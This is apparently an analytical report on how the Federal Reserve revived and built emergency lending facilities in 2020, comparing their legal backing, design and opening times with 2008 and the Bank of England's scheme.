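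The CPFF and MMLF kept their original Treasury backing instead of switching to CARES Act money, and the PDCF had no Treasury backing, so the December limits do not cover any of the three. Neither Held nor Singh could explain why the Treasury left the CPFF and MMLF with their original backing, but that choice made those two facilities easier to repeat.

As of October 2024, Section 13(3) still had the conditions Congress added in 2010, and Congress does not appear to have changed them since. In 2026 the Fed could probably reopen the PDCF on much the same legal basis as in 2020. It would need Treasury approval but no Treasury money.

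The CPFF would probably need money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund again, and Menand's doubts about that use of the fund would still apply. The MMLF has a further problem because the CARES Act's suspension of the money fund prohibition expired at the end of 2020. The Fed could copy the loan terms, but the Treasury's lawyers would have to explain why $10 billion of protection for the facility was not another guarantee for the industry. Otherwise the Fed would have to find different security or ask Congress to suspend the prohibition again.

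## Where did the 2008 playbook not fit?

The three relaunched facilities dealt with short-term private debt. In March 2020 the panic also reached Treasury securities, corporate bonds, municipal debt and bank loans to mid-sized companies. The Fed had no old term sheet for any of these. It could reuse some parts, such as the special purpose vehicle, but its staff had to work out most of the terms from scratch.

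### Treasury securities

Frightened investors bought Treasury securities in 2008 because they were safe, but in March 2020 investors sold them to raise cash. Daleep Singh told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that foreign central banks alone sold about $150 billion that month, the most on record, and kept much of the money as cash.

The Fed responded mainly by buying securities. On 23 March it replaced its target of at least $700 billion of Treasury and mortgage securities with a promise to buy as much as the markets needed to work smoothly (Federal Reserve, 2020). It didn't need Section 13(3) for this because its ordinary powers cover government securities.

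The Fed also wanted foreign central banks to stop selling Treasury securities. It had kept some of its swap lines from 2008, which let a foreign central bank borrow dollars against its own currency, and it extended them to 14 central banks. But several of the largest holders of Treasuries, including China, had no swap line. On 31 March the Fed therefore announced a repo facility that let foreign central banks exchange Treasuries for dollars and buy them back later, so they could raise cash without selling on the open market. The New York Fed offered this to about 30 institutions and did not publish their names, in case borrowing made them look weak. Singh thought the swap lines and the repo facility together covered well over 80 per cent of foreign official holdings.

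### Corporate bonds

The CPFF could lend to a company for three months, which was little help to one that had planned to sell a four-year bond. On 23 March the Fed announced a facility to buy new bonds directly from companies and another to buy existing bonds from investors. Michael Held told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that staff did much of the initial work over a weekend. Officials wanted to announce something early, but with enough detail to show they were serious.

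The Fed's two corporate bond facilities each started with $10 billion of Treasury equity. On 9 April the Fed raised this to $50 billion for the facility buying new bonds and $25 billion for the one buying existing bonds, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. For every dollar of equity, a facility could buy $10 of investment-grade bonds but only $7 of lower-rated bonds. Together, the two facilities could buy up to $750 billion, with no more than 1.5 per cent of that, or $11.25 billion, from any one company. According to Singh, they held only about $14 billion at the end of 2020.

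Held considered these facilities closer to the Fed's earlier work than the municipal facility was. Staff had negotiated with other creditors when the Fed held troubled assets after the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG. But officials worried that lending to ordinary companies for years at a time would be hard to stop, and that they were taking over the work of private investors or other parts of the government.

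Officials excluded bonds issued by banks, which make up about a quarter of the market. Singh said banks had plenty of cash and had not asked for help. Held gave much of the credit for that to the supervision and regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, so in this case the reforms had left the Fed with less to do.

When Singh left in February 2021, the Fed had still not decided what to do about companies that failed to repay. After 2008 it had tried to get the best return for taxpayers from its troubled assets, even if selling them disrupted markets. Singh and his colleagues feared that doing the same in 2020 would damage a weak economy. BlackRock, the asset manager that ran the bond purchases, had no contract to handle defaults.

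### Cities and states

Kent Hiteshew, a specialist the Board hired in March 2020, described the turmoil in the municipal bond market in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Municipal Liquidity Facility* (2020). Interest rates rose more than 2.25 percentage points in nine trading days, and investors withdrew over $41 billion from municipal bond funds in less than three weeks. Most new bond sales fell through. State and local governments would soon need more cash, partly because the federal government had moved its income tax deadline from April to July and many states collect their own income tax at the same time.

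The Fed had never directly supported the municipal debt market before. Accepting variable-rate municipal notes in the MMLF quickly brought down short-term municipal rates, but governments also needed a lender for loans of one to three years. Held called the Municipal Liquidity Facility "really outside our normal wheelhouse". The New York Fed hired two law firms to help design it, one with experience on the lenders' side of municipal deals and the other on the borrowers'. Hiteshew, who had spent his career in municipal finance and had led the Treasury's response to Puerto Rico's debt crisis, worked on the facility full-time. According to *Department of the Treasury Responses to Questions from the Congressional Oversight Commission*, the Treasury and the Fed set the terms together, while the Fed did the financial, legal and market analysis.

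The designers first had to decide who could borrow. About 50,000 public bodies issue municipal bonds, and the Fed could not have dealt with even a small share of them at once. So under the first term sheet, on 9 April, only the states, the District of Columbia, cities with more than a million people and counties with more than two million could borrow. States could pass money on to smaller cities and counties.

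Each government could borrow up to 20 per cent of the revenue it had raised itself in 2017. Applied to every state and local government, that comes to roughly $500 billion, the maximum size of the facility. Governments had sold less than $100 billion of short-term notes in 2019. In a New York Fed article, *The Municipal Liquidity Facility* (2022), Hiteshew explains that the $500 billion maximum was meant to convince investors of the Fed's commitment, not to estimate demand.

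Suppose a city with a high AA rating raised $1 billion of its own revenue in 2017. It could sell up to $200 million of notes to the facility at 1.75 percentage points over the overnight index swap rate. With the swap rate at 0.10 per cent, borrowing the full amount would cost the city $3.7 million a year in interest, plus a one-time fee of $200,000. The margin was as high as 5.9 points for governments with weaker credit. In August the Fed cut all these margins by half a point, but most governments could still borrow more cheaply from private investors. Only Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority used the facility, borrowing about $6.6 billion in total.

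The population limits drew criticism. On 27 April the Fed lowered them to 250,000 for cities and 500,000 for counties, and in June it let every state have at least two eligible cities or counties. Mike Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argued in *Testimony before the House Financial Services Committee* (2021) that Black and brown communities paid punitive rates because of the delay. Hiteshew had testified that he knew of no smaller city or county having trouble borrowing at affordable rates. But he testified in September 2020, after the market had recovered, so his evidence does not refute Konczal's complaint about the spring.

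Some members of Congress also asked why the Fed bought existing corporate bonds but not existing municipal ones. Held said officials wanted to do no more than was necessary in an unusual market. They also worried about defaults, because bankruptcy law treats governments differently from companies, and because a central bank that tries to collect from a city or state soon ends up in a political dispute. The Fed did evaluate buying shares in municipal bond funds, as Hiteshew confirmed in Financial Advisor's *Fed Has Considered Muni Fund Purchases*.

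### Mid-sized companies

The hardest borrowers to reach were mid-sized companies, which depend on banks. They were too big for the government's small-business loans but too small to sell bonds. TALF, the 2008 facility Singh had favoured in February, could do little for them because it lends only against securities, and banks rarely package loans to such companies into securities.

On 23 March the Fed said only that it expected to announce a Main Street lending programme soon. The other new facilities had term sheets that day, but the law firm Seyfarth told its clients that "no details were released" for Main Street. Held said the Fed spoke this early because officials hoped the promise alone would help, and because they remembered complaints that the government had done too little for ordinary businesses after 2008. He was less certain about this programme because the Boston Fed ran it, but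 The Wall Street Journal also reported that the Fed wanted to show it could help people beyond Wall Street.

An early announcement was probably less useful for Main Street than in the bond market. A bond investor who expects the Fed to buy may start buying the same day, but a company whose bank has refused it a loan still has no money until the programme opens. Arseneau, Fillat and colleagues (2022), Federal Reserve economists and officials, found that companies wanted loans most in spring 2020, but Main Street did not buy its first loan until July.

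The designers could not start from standard terms, because banks tailor each of these loans to the borrower. The Fed also could not quickly hire enough loan officers to assess thousands of companies. So it decided that banks would make the loans and it would buy 95 per cent of each one through a special purpose vehicle. Banks would take little risk, but their 5 per cent share gave them a reason to choose borrowers carefully.

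Suppose a company earned $5 million in 2019 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and already owed $12 million. The basic version of the programme capped its total debt at four times those earnings, or $20 million, so it could borrow another $8 million. The bank would sell $7.6 million of the loan to the vehicle and keep $400,000. It could charge the company up to $80,000 for arranging the loan, and the vehicle would pay the bank $19,000 a year to manage it. If the company repaid only half the principal, the bank would lose $200,000 and the vehicle would lose $3.8 million. A bank could therefore lose more on a bad loan than it earned in fees, and it would still have to assess the company and do all the paperwork.

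The Fed had one distant precedent for its Main Street lending programme. From 1934 until Congress repealed the power in 1958, Reserve Banks could lend to businesses directly or share a loan with a bank that kept at least 20 per cent of the risk. Nobody could build a modern programme from that, and Arseneau and colleagues write that Main Street had "no blueprint". The Boston Fed had to build an online portal, fraud checks and accounting systems, and staff wrote about 100 pages of answers to questions.

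The programme bought 1,830 loans worth $17.5 billion, about half of that in its last month. Arseneau and colleagues attribute the low total partly to weaker demand after the spring and partly to the limits on debt and the complicated rules. Many banks preferred to lend outside the programme when they could.

| Borrowers | Treasury money promised | Maximum purchases | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies (bonds) | $75 billion | $750 billion | About $14 billion |
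| Cities and states | $35 billion | $500 billion | About $6.6 billion |
| Mid-sized companies and nonprofits | $75 billion | $600 billion | $17.5 billion |

Konczal argued that the bond and municipal facilities did more good than these totals suggest, because they lowered interest rates for borrowers who never used them. He did not make the same claim for Main Street.

### Two tools left unused

The Fed also did not need to revive the Term Auction Facility, which it used in 2008 because many banks avoided the discount window for fear of looking desperate. In 2020 officials tried to reduce the stigma itself. Singh recalled that JPMorgan told investors in February that it would use the window and expected other large banks to do the same, and that eight banks later borrowed together. The Fed also changed its published figures so that outsiders could not easily guess from regional totals which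 bank had borrowed. Singh, quoting from memory, said discount window loans rose from about $3 billion in February to $100 billion in March. Even a smaller rise would have left little for an auction to add.

The Fed's reason for not reviving the Term Securities Lending Facility is less certain. In 2008 it lent Treasury securities to dealers in exchange for riskier collateral, and the dealers could use those securities to borrow cash. Singh had asked his teams about reviving it. His interviewer, Steven Kelly, suggested that the Fed didn't need it because investors were not rushing into Treasury securities as they had in 2008. Singh neither confirmed nor rejected this, but it makes sense because dealers needed cash, which the PDCF already lent them.

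### A rule that encouraged investors to leave

Reforms after 2008 had left banks stronger, but one of them made prime money market funds more fragile. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that let a fund charge departing investors up to 2 per cent, or suspend withdrawals, if its weekly liquid assets (those it could turn into cash within about a week) fell below 30 per cent of its total assets. Below 10 per cent, a fund had to charge 1 per cent unless its board decided that this would hurt investors. The restrictions were meant to slow a run that had already started.

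The threat of a fee could easily outweigh the extra income from a prime fund. Suppose a company has $10 million in a prime fund that pays 0.2 percentage points a year more than a government fund. Staying another month earns it about $1,700 extra, but a 2 per cent fee would cost it $200,000. If the company thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance of that fee within the month, it is better off leaving now. A suspension might be worse, because the company may need the money for wages.

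The rule also made much of a fund's cash unusable in practice. If a $100 million fund with $35 million of weekly liquid assets pays out $7.2 million from those assets, it has $27.8 million left out of $92.8 million, which is just under 30 per cent. To stay above that level, managers had to sell other assets, even at a bad price.

No fund imposed a fee or suspended withdrawals in March 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023), so the damage came from the fear of restrictions. The main evidence is that investors withdrew faster from institutional funds with fewer liquid assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) also concluded that the possibility of restrictions made the run worse, because each investor had more reason to leave when others did.

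Retail investors did not respond to their own fund's liquidity in this way. But Anadu and colleagues cite research showing that investors withdrew more money from retail funds if the same company also ran an institutional prime fund. Retail investors may have been following institutional investors, in which case the rule could have hurt some retail funds indirectly. Economists at the Federal Reserve, including one of Anadu's co-authors, had warned in 2014 that fees and suspensions might cause runs.

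The SEC eventually acknowledged that the provisions "had unintended consequences" in March 2020, in a release quoted by Dechert's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms; Form PF Amendments*. In July 2023 it abolished the power to suspend withdrawals through these gates and removed the link between fees and the liquidity threshold (SEC, 2023). The commissioners approved the changes three to two, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023).

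### The moral hazard dispute

The Fed had rescued money market funds twice in 12 years, as InvestmentNews' *SEC overhauls money-market fund rules to thwart rapid outflows* noted. This is a problem for anyone who wants rescue plans ready in advance, because expecting a rescue can create moral hazard, the risk that people become less careful when someone else will bear their losses. If investors in prime funds expect the Fed to step in whenever the risk becomes serious, they earn the extra income without bearing all of that risk. Fund managers also have less reason to hold cash, which earns less than commercial paper.

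Officials worried less about moral hazard in 2020 than in 2008, according to The Wall Street Journal. Fed chair Jerome Powell said that businesses "didn't close because of anything they did wrong". That is a good argument for helping a restaurant chain or an airline, since it is unreasonable to expect companies to prepare for every pandemic by themselves. It is much weaker for prime funds because, although the virus was new, the 2008 crisis had already shown that investors could run from them.

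A better argument for helping the funds is that letting them fail would also have punished the companies that sold them commercial paper, and those companies' workers, who had no say in how the funds managed their cash. A collapse in short-term lending could have cost far more than the support did, and the MMLF's borrowers repaid every loan. On this view, the Fed should lend during the panic and regulators should make the funds safer afterwards.

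The run also counts against the strongest version of the objection, because investors who were certain of a rescue would have had little reason to withdraw a third of the money in institutional prime funds. But the evidence from March 2020 can't rule out that investors still expected help eventually and that managers held less cash as a result.

Ready documents probably add little to the problem compared with the rescues themselves. The New York Fed kept its Doomsday Book secret, so investors could not have relied on its contents, but everyone could see what the Fed had done in 2008. Destroying the old term sheets would slow the next response without making anyone forget the earlier rescues.

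The case for lending first and regulating later depends on regulators following through, and their first attempt after 2008 is not encouraging. The 2023 amendments are a more direct attempt to make funds and their investors bear the costs of a run. They raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 per cent, and the minimum share a fund can turn into cash within a day from 10 to 25 per cent, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Finalizes Amendments to Money Market Fund Rules*. Institutional prime funds lost 33 per cent of their assets in the 2020 run. At that rate, a $100 million fund would have to pay out $33 million. With $30 million of weekly liquid assets, it would have to sell other assets to do so, while with $50 million it would have $17 million left.

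Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must also charge departing investors a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial, according to Davis Polk's *SEC adopts money market fund reforms*. The fee makes departing investors pay for the asset sales they cause. But an investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow can still avoid it by leaving today, so some of the incentive to leave early remains. The SEC had also proposed swing pricing, which would have lowered the price paid to departing investors to reflect the cost of selling assets, but dropped it after fierce opposition from the industry.

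The 2023 amendments to money fund regulation removed the rule that did the most obvious harm and gave funds enough cash, on average, to meet a run the size of the last one. They did not take away the Fed's power to lend. Legal doubts about Treasury support for another MMLF may make investors less sure of a third rescue, but after two rescues they have good reason to expect one.

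## How much time did the templates save?

The main argument for keeping old emergency documents is that they save time. The Fed can gain or lose time between the first strain in a market and the decision to help, between the decision and the announcement, and between the announcement and the day a facility opens. Old term sheets should be most useful after officials have decided to act, since they don't help officials detect a run.

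### The dates in both crises

Most of the dates below come from studies by Fed staff: Martin and McLaughlin for the 2020 PDCF, Anadu and colleagues for the money fund facilities, and Boyarchenko and colleagues for the CPFF. The Fed rarely discloses when officials decided to act, so the table shows the time from strain to announcement as a single interval.

| Facility | Strain begins | Announced | Opened | Strain to announcement | Announcement to opening |
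|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDCF 2008 | No clear date | 16 March | 17 March | Unknown | 1 day |
| PDCF 2020 | No clear date | 17 March | 20 March | Unknown | 3 days |
| AMLF 2008 | 15 September | 19 September | 22 September | 4 days | 3 days |
| MMLF 2020 | 6 March | 18 March | 23 March | 12 days | 5 days |
| CPFF 2008 | 15 September | 7 October | 27 October | 22 days | 20 days |
| CPFF 2020 | 6 March | 17 March | 14 April | 11 days | 28 days |

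Strain in the repo market built up gradually in both crises, so the PDCF has no clear date to count from. Commercial paper has no obvious one either, so the commercial paper rows use the day the run on money market funds began, because those funds were the largest buyers of the paper.

All three facilities took longer to open after their announcements in 2020 than in 2008, even counting only weekdays. The original PDCF and the AMLF opened on the first weekday after their announcements, while the 2020 PDCF and the MMLF opened on the third. The CPFF took 14 weekdays to open in 2008 and 20 in 2020.

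The time from strain to announcement halved for commercial paper, from 22 days in 2008 to 11 in 2020, but tripled for money market funds, from 4 days to 12. Companies that needed the CPFF waited almost as long in 2020 (39 days from the start of the run) as in 2008 (42 days).

### Seven months against two days

The Fed clearly covered several markets faster in 2020 than in 2008. In 2008 it announced the PDCF in March and the CPFF 205 days later, in October. In 2020 it announced all three facilities in less than 37 hours.

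Most of those 205 days were not delay, because dealers had stopped borrowing from the PDCF by the middle of 2008 and the run on money market funds began only when Lehman failed in September. A fairer comparison counts from the start of each run. The Fed took 22 days to announce facilities for both money market funds and commercial paper in 2008 and 12 days in 2020, a saving of ten days.

The templates probably account for some of the ten. In 2008 the lawyers first planned a commercial paper vehicle owned by private investors and had to change the plan when no investors came forward, a mistake nobody had to repeat in 2020.

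But officials had also changed their minds about how fast to move. Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, had worked at the Treasury in 2008. He told colleagues in March 2020 that the Treasury and the Fed had repeatedly done too little, too late in that crisis because they could not tell whether the worst had arrived. This time he wanted to err on the side of doing too much. Michael Held, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that in 2008 the Fed would set up one facility, adjust it, and then set up another, perhaps months later. In 2020, he said, it went "from zero to 100 over a weekend". Having learned this lesson, the Fed would have moved faster in 2020 even without its 2008 documents.

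### What was still undecided on 15 March

Kashkari was speaking at the Sunday meeting, two days before the CPFF announcement. The transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, is the best evidence of how far the Fed had got with the relaunch. It became public in January 2026, after what Axios calls the customary five-year lag.

Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, said that well-established companies had been contacting her since Friday because they could not sell as much commercial paper as they wanted. She asked when the Fed would need a facility for that market. Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, replied that the proposed measures were aimed at Treasury and mortgage securities and would not necessarily help the commercial paper market.

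Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed then asked how the work on a commercial paper facility was going. Andreas Lehnert, the Board's director of financial stability, said that staff in Washington and New York had identified the policy questions the Board would have to settle for what he called "CPFF 2.0". One was which companies to help. The 2008 facility had bought only top-rated paper, but the market for lower-rated paper had grown a lot since then, and Lehnert thought the companies issuing it were under the most pressure.

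Fed chair Jerome Powell told the Committee that staff could not finish the commercial paper facility (CPFF) in time for that day's package, but that the Fed could move very quickly and would probably have to. He expected to discuss the open questions later that day. The Fed announced the facility on Tuesday morning.

So the Fed went from open questions to published terms in less than two days. The template probably helped most here, because it gave officials a default answer to each question. The Fed answered Lehnert's question by keeping the 2008 rule and buying only top-rated paper, with a small exception for companies that were downgraded later. Without an earlier rule, officials might have argued much longer about the weaker borrowers.

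The template did not help Fed officials recognise the run on money market funds. Lehnert told the meeting that a run like the one in 2008 was not "yet, anyway, a feature". By Anadu and colleagues' dating, the run had begun nine days earlier. Kaplan said his contacts expected a run that week, and Lehnert had heard similar talk. Logan had already reported that money funds were selling commercial paper, or had stopped buying it, as investors withdrew their money.

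In fairness to Lehnert, the researchers chose 6 March with hindsight, and withdrawals were smaller at first. The 2008 run was obvious from the start because a well-known fund publicly broke the buck the day after Lehman failed. This difference in visibility explains part of the gap between 4 days and 12.

Some officials were also unsure whether to help the funds. Eric Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, told the meeting that it was very important for government money funds to survive, but he was "not as certain that we should do much to actually support the prime funds". Three days later the Fed announced the MMLF to support them, and assigned the Boston Fed to run it. Officials have to settle this kind of disagreement themselves, but a ready template lets work start as soon as they do.

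Having a tool ready also doesn't mean that officials will use it. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said the Term Auction Facility would not be hard to restart, and several participants wanted it in the package. But the Fed chose to try the discount window first and never brought the auctions back.

### The weeks before the count begins

The dates in the table also leave out preparation. Daleep Singh, who ran the New York Fed's Markets Group, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that he became serious about the old facilities at the end of February. He recalled that Adidas had lost about 85 per cent of its sales in China. By 24 February every US government bond, even 30-year bonds, yielded less than the Fed's overnight target rate, a sign that investors expected the Fed to cut rates soon. Singh and his colleagues then told their teams to work out how to restart the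 PDCF, the CPFF and others.

Singh's request came roughly 18 to 22 days before the 2020 CPFF announcement. In 2008, the Fed announced the first CPFF 22 days after Lehman failed. If the 2020 count starts with Singh's request, the Fed took almost as long to announce the copy as it had taken to announce the original.

This comparison is too harsh. Singh's teams were preparing for something that might not happen, and on 2 March Logan still described money markets as resilient. The 2008 dates may also leave out earlier work that nobody has described in such detail. But it is also misleading to say that the Fed relaunched its facilities "within days." Anyone who wants to match its speed should plan for about three weeks of preparation on top of the filed documents, and even after that, the Fed had unresolved policy questions.

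Held also described preparation that had nothing to do with lending. In February the New York Fed took out plans it had written for SARS and other outbreaks, which covered travel, sick employees and when to send people home. It checked whether staff had laptops and whether its systems could carry enough video calls. The Fed had not written the plans for anything on the scale of COVID-19, but by his account they left staff relatively well prepared to build facilities from home in March.

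### Why the facilities opened more slowly

Remote work is the most obvious explanation for the slower openings. Held thought that staff had been at home for about a week when markets seized up, and they were still learning to use video calls. Logan told the 15 March meeting that much of the financial industry was working in teams split between locations, which raised the risk of mistakes.

Competing work may have mattered more. On the Friday before the meeting, Logan's desk bought $37 billion of Treasury securities, three times its previous daily record, in six operations over five hours. It planned to buy $40 billion on the Monday. She warned the Committee that her staff would be working at full capacity and might have to delay or reschedule some operations. The New York Fed was also starting several facilities at once, whereas in March 2008 it had started two, the PDCF and the Term Securities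 Lending Facility, both for primary dealers. Singh said that whenever managers reassigned someone, they had to weigh the effect on the job that person left.

New legal requirements could have lengthened the time to announcement but not the time from announcement to opening, because the Board's vote and the Treasury Secretary's approval both come before the announcement. The Treasury's money could have delayed the opening itself. On 23 March, the Fed changed how that money backed the CPFF, along with several other terms, so lawyers and operations staff were still working on new terms six days after the announcement. The PDCF had no Treasury money, but it still took three days to open, compared with one in 2008.

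The CPFF needed contracts with PIMCO and State Street before it could trade. The New York Fed had used both firms for the first CPFF, which should have made the contracts easier to write. But officials were more careful about conflicts of interest in 2020, and Held said they wanted controls that would satisfy later investigators. This extra care could have used up some of the time saved.

The changes to the PDCF were mostly practical, such as longer loans and haircuts that suited the clearing bank's systems. The original was also more urgent. The Fed announced it on the Sunday that JPMorgan agreed to take over Bear Stearns, and wanted it running before other dealers faced their lenders on Monday. In March 2020 dealers could already borrow very large sums against government securities through the Fed's repo operations, so they could more easily wait three days for the PDCF.

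This evidence is too weak to show how much each cause contributed to the delay. The openings of other facilities in 2020 are a better guide to what slows the Fed down.

### Facilities with and without a template

If templates were the main reason facilities opened quickly, the revived facilities should have opened first and the new ones last. The next table shows how many days passed between when each facility's first terms were published and when it was ready for business.

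| 2020 facility | 2008 version | Who dealt with the Fed | Days to opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDCF | Yes | Primary dealers | 3 |
| MMLF | Yes | Banks | 5 |
| Repo for foreign central banks | No | Central banks with New York Fed accounts | 6 |
| Loans against Paycheck Protection Program loans | No | Banks and other lenders | 7 |
| CPFF | Yes | Companies, through dealers | 28 |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility | No | States, cities and counties | 47 |
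| Purchases of existing corporate bonds | No | Investors and dealers | 50 |
| TALF | Yes | Investors in asset-backed securities | 86 |
| Main Street | No | Banks lending to mid-sized companies | 88 |
| Purchases of new corporate bonds | No | Large companies | 98 |

In the table, facilities with 2008 versions did not consistently open faster than new ones. Two entirely new facilities opened within a week, the repo facility for foreign central banks and one that lent to banks against their government-guaranteed loans to small businesses. In both cases, most of the institutions served already had accounts or lending agreements with a Reserve Bank.

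The quick facilities all seem to have served dealers, banks and foreign central banks through existing accounts, contracts and payment systems. The slow facilities had to admit new users or handle a new kind of transaction. Main Street is a partial exception because many of its banks had long-standing relationships with the Fed, though no existing system could process the business loans it bought.

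TALF is the clearest case of a facility that opened slowly despite having a template. The Fed had made loans through it from 2009 to 2010, and Singh had favoured it in February 2020. The Fed announced the 2020 version on 23 March, but investors could not request loans until 17 June. The Municipal Liquidity Facility, which had no template, was ready in about half the time.

TALF loans lasted three years, and for each one an investor had to choose securities, arrange the loan through an agent and put up some of its own money. Officials also had to decide which securities to accept. Singh said adding some types would have taken only modest staff time, while adding others would have meant renegotiating the term sheet. The asset-backed market had also improved by June, which reduced the pressure to hurry.

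Even so, the new TALF opened sooner after its announcement than the old one. The Fed announced the original on 25 November 2008 and took the first loan requests on 17 March 2009, 112 days later. The 2020 version took 26 fewer days. TALF took longer to open than the other revived facilities, but it was the only one that opened faster than its 2008 version. A template may save more time when a facility is complicated, because there is more to copy, but this is a guess based on one example.

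The new facilities were also harder to build than the CPFF because they involved longer loans and more credit risk. If the CPFF had been new in 2020, it would probably have taken more than 28 days, but not necessarily 47 or 98. The differences are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the time the template saved than as an estimate of it.

The Fed had no model for the terms of Main Street or the corporate bond facilities, and it took longer to publish terms for Main Street. It first mentioned Main Street on 23 March and published the terms 17 days later. For the corporate bond facilities, staff did much of the initial work over a weekend and published terms with the announcement. Held said those terms "evolved a lot over time" before either facility opened, so a first draft can be quick if officials are willing to keep rewriting it. By contrast, the CPFF's terms needed only one substantial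 revision before the facility opened.

### The Bank of England's six days

The Bank of England announced its own commercial paper scheme, the Covid Corporate Financing Facility, on the same day the Fed announced the CPFF. The Bank's scheme opened six days later, on 23 March, three weeks before the CPFF bought any commercial paper.

The Bank of England also had a template. The British government announced a programme of asset purchases on 19 January 2009, and the Bank bought its first commercial paper under it 25 days later, on 13 February. In 2020 the British interval was 19 days shorter than in the earlier crisis, while the American one was 8 days longer.

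The comparison is not exact, because the 2009 announcement covered several kinds of asset and commercial paper was only part of the work. The American market is also larger, with hundreds of issuers. But the British scheme had its own complication, since it accepted companies that had never sold commercial paper before. Remote work cannot explain the difference, because the British government announced its first national lockdown on the evening the scheme opened.

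The Bank's staff ran the purchases themselves, and the British Treasury promised to cover any losses. The Fed hired outside managers, set up a company to receive $10 billion from the US Treasury and charged every issuer a registration fee. These arrangements, some of which followed from American law, gave the Fed more protection and a clearer public record. They may also account for much of the three weeks. If so, reusing the 2008 template had a drawback as well as a benefit, because the design the Fed copied was elaborate.

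### Did the announcement do the work?

A slow opening matters less if the announcement alone calms the market. Three-month paper issued in late March would mature in June, when the CPFF would be open and could refinance the issuer.

The interest rates that Boyarchenko and colleagues report allow a rough test. The rates are in basis points over the overnight index swap rate for the same period. The CPFF made its first purchases on 14 April, so any improvement before then happened without them.

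| Commercial paper | 17 March | Later high | 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week, top-rated nonfinancial | 117 | None reported | 11 |
| One-week, top-rated financial | 46 | None reported | 1 |
| One-week, second-tier nonfinancial | 322 | None reported | 93 |
| One-week, second-tier financial | Not reported | 373 on 24 March | 187 |
| Three-month, top-rated nonfinancial | About 180 | 322 on 1 April | 125 |
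| Three-month, top-rated financial | Not reported | 242 on 26 March | 98 |

The one-week rates seem to strongly support an announcement effect. They began to fall as soon as the Fed announced the facility, and were almost normal for top-rated nonfinancial companies by the time it opened.

But the CPFF did not buy one-week paper. One-week paper sold on 18 March came due on 25 March, almost three weeks before the facility could have refinanced it. The facility should have reassured three-month lenders most, but three-month rates for nonfinancial companies took the longest to respond and kept rising for another two weeks.

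Other facilities better match the timing of the fall in one-week rates. The PDCF opened on 20 March and the MMLF on 23 March, and both gave holders of short-term paper a way to turn it into cash. Anadu and colleagues found that overnight rates on top-rated paper had returned to normal by 1 April, about a week after the MMLF opened. Three-month rates for nonfinancial companies peaked that same day. Since the Fed announced the PDCF and the MMLF within two days of the CPFF, the immediate fall in one-week rates could also be a response to all three announcements.

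The Fed had cut the CPFF's price to 110 basis points on 23 March, so at the peak companies were paying 212 basis points more than the facility would soon charge. On $100 million for 90 days, the difference cost an extra $530,000. A company would pay this only if it could not wait or doubted that it would qualify. The announced price did not hold down market rates while the facility was closed. By opening day the market rate had fallen to 125 basis points, close to the facility's price. This suggests that the promise became more effective as the opening got nearer, although the large package of new facilities that the Fed announced on 9 April may also have lowered rates.

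There are two reasons not to dismiss the announcement effect entirely. First, few companies may have been selling three-month paper in late March, so the average rate could reflect a handful of desperate borrowers. Second, Logan told the 15 March meeting that many traders expected the CPFF in that day's package or shortly after. If rates on 17 March already partly reflected this expectation, a comparison starting that day understates the effect.

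Fear of default also kept some rates high, and a promise to refinance top-rated companies could only partly ease that fear. One-week rates fell less at first for airlines, hotels and other companies in the industries that lost the most jobs. Their rates did not fall as far as other companies' until the economic outlook improved in the summer.

In May 2020 testimony published by the Federal Reserve, Powell credited the "announcement and implementation" of the CPFF and MMLF, taken together, with improving short-term markets and stopping the rapid withdrawals from money funds. The evidence hardly supports a more precise claim, though implementation clearly mattered for the MMLF, since heavy withdrawals continued between its announcement and its opening.

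An announcement can also work without a template. Held thought the first announcement of the corporate bond facilities "did a lot to help start the healing", though the Fed had never run anything like them and bought nothing through them for seven weeks. The bond market's reaction suggests that investors care more about whether the central bank is willing to act than whether they have seen the term sheet before, though familiar terms may still strengthen an announcement, as Held also argued.

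### Easier, but not clearly faster

Boyarchenko and colleagues conclude that it was "much easier to revive a prior facility than to build one from scratch". They also stress how quickly the Fed could announce the three facilities, and the dates support this. They do not claim that the CPFF opened faster than in 2008.

Their claim is about effort, which the dates do not measure. A team with a contract to copy can finish in the same number of days with fewer people, and the Fed needed those people elsewhere. In 2008 it could focus on one or two facilities at a time. In 2020 the New York Fed had to start seven facilities in about three months, by Singh's count, while buying record amounts of Treasury securities. The templates may have saved a great deal of staff time, which the Fed used to cover more markets rather than to open each facility sooner.

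This would explain why the people involved remember the templates as a great help even though the opening dates show no time saved. The explanation would be easy to check if the Fed published how many people worked on each facility and for how long, but none of the studies of the three facilities gives those figures.

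## How much depended on people rather than documents?

The original PDCF opened faster than anything the Fed revived in 2020, although nobody had an earlier version to copy. Patrick Parkinson, an economist who worked on it at the Board, explained how in the Federal Reserve Board's *Transcript of Research & Statistics Centennial Conference* (2023). After the attacks of September 2001, the Bank of New York, which did much of Wall Street's back-office work, took almost a week to get running again, and this disrupted the tri-party repo market. Parkinson and colleagues at the New York Fed then worked to make that market sturdier. He called the project "not terribly successful", but it taught them how the market worked and gave them contacts there, so they could set up the PDCF quickly when Bear Stearns lost its repo funding in March 2008.

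Knowledge of this kind can leave with the people who have it. Twelve years later, some of them had gone.

### Who had served in both crises

| Official | In 2008 | In March 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Van Der Weide | Lawyer, Board | General counsel, Board | Still in post in March 2026 |
| Andreas Lehnert | Economist, Board | Director of financial stability, Board | Still in post in November 2023 |
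| Eric Rosengren | President, Boston Fed | President, Boston Fed | Retired in September 2021 |
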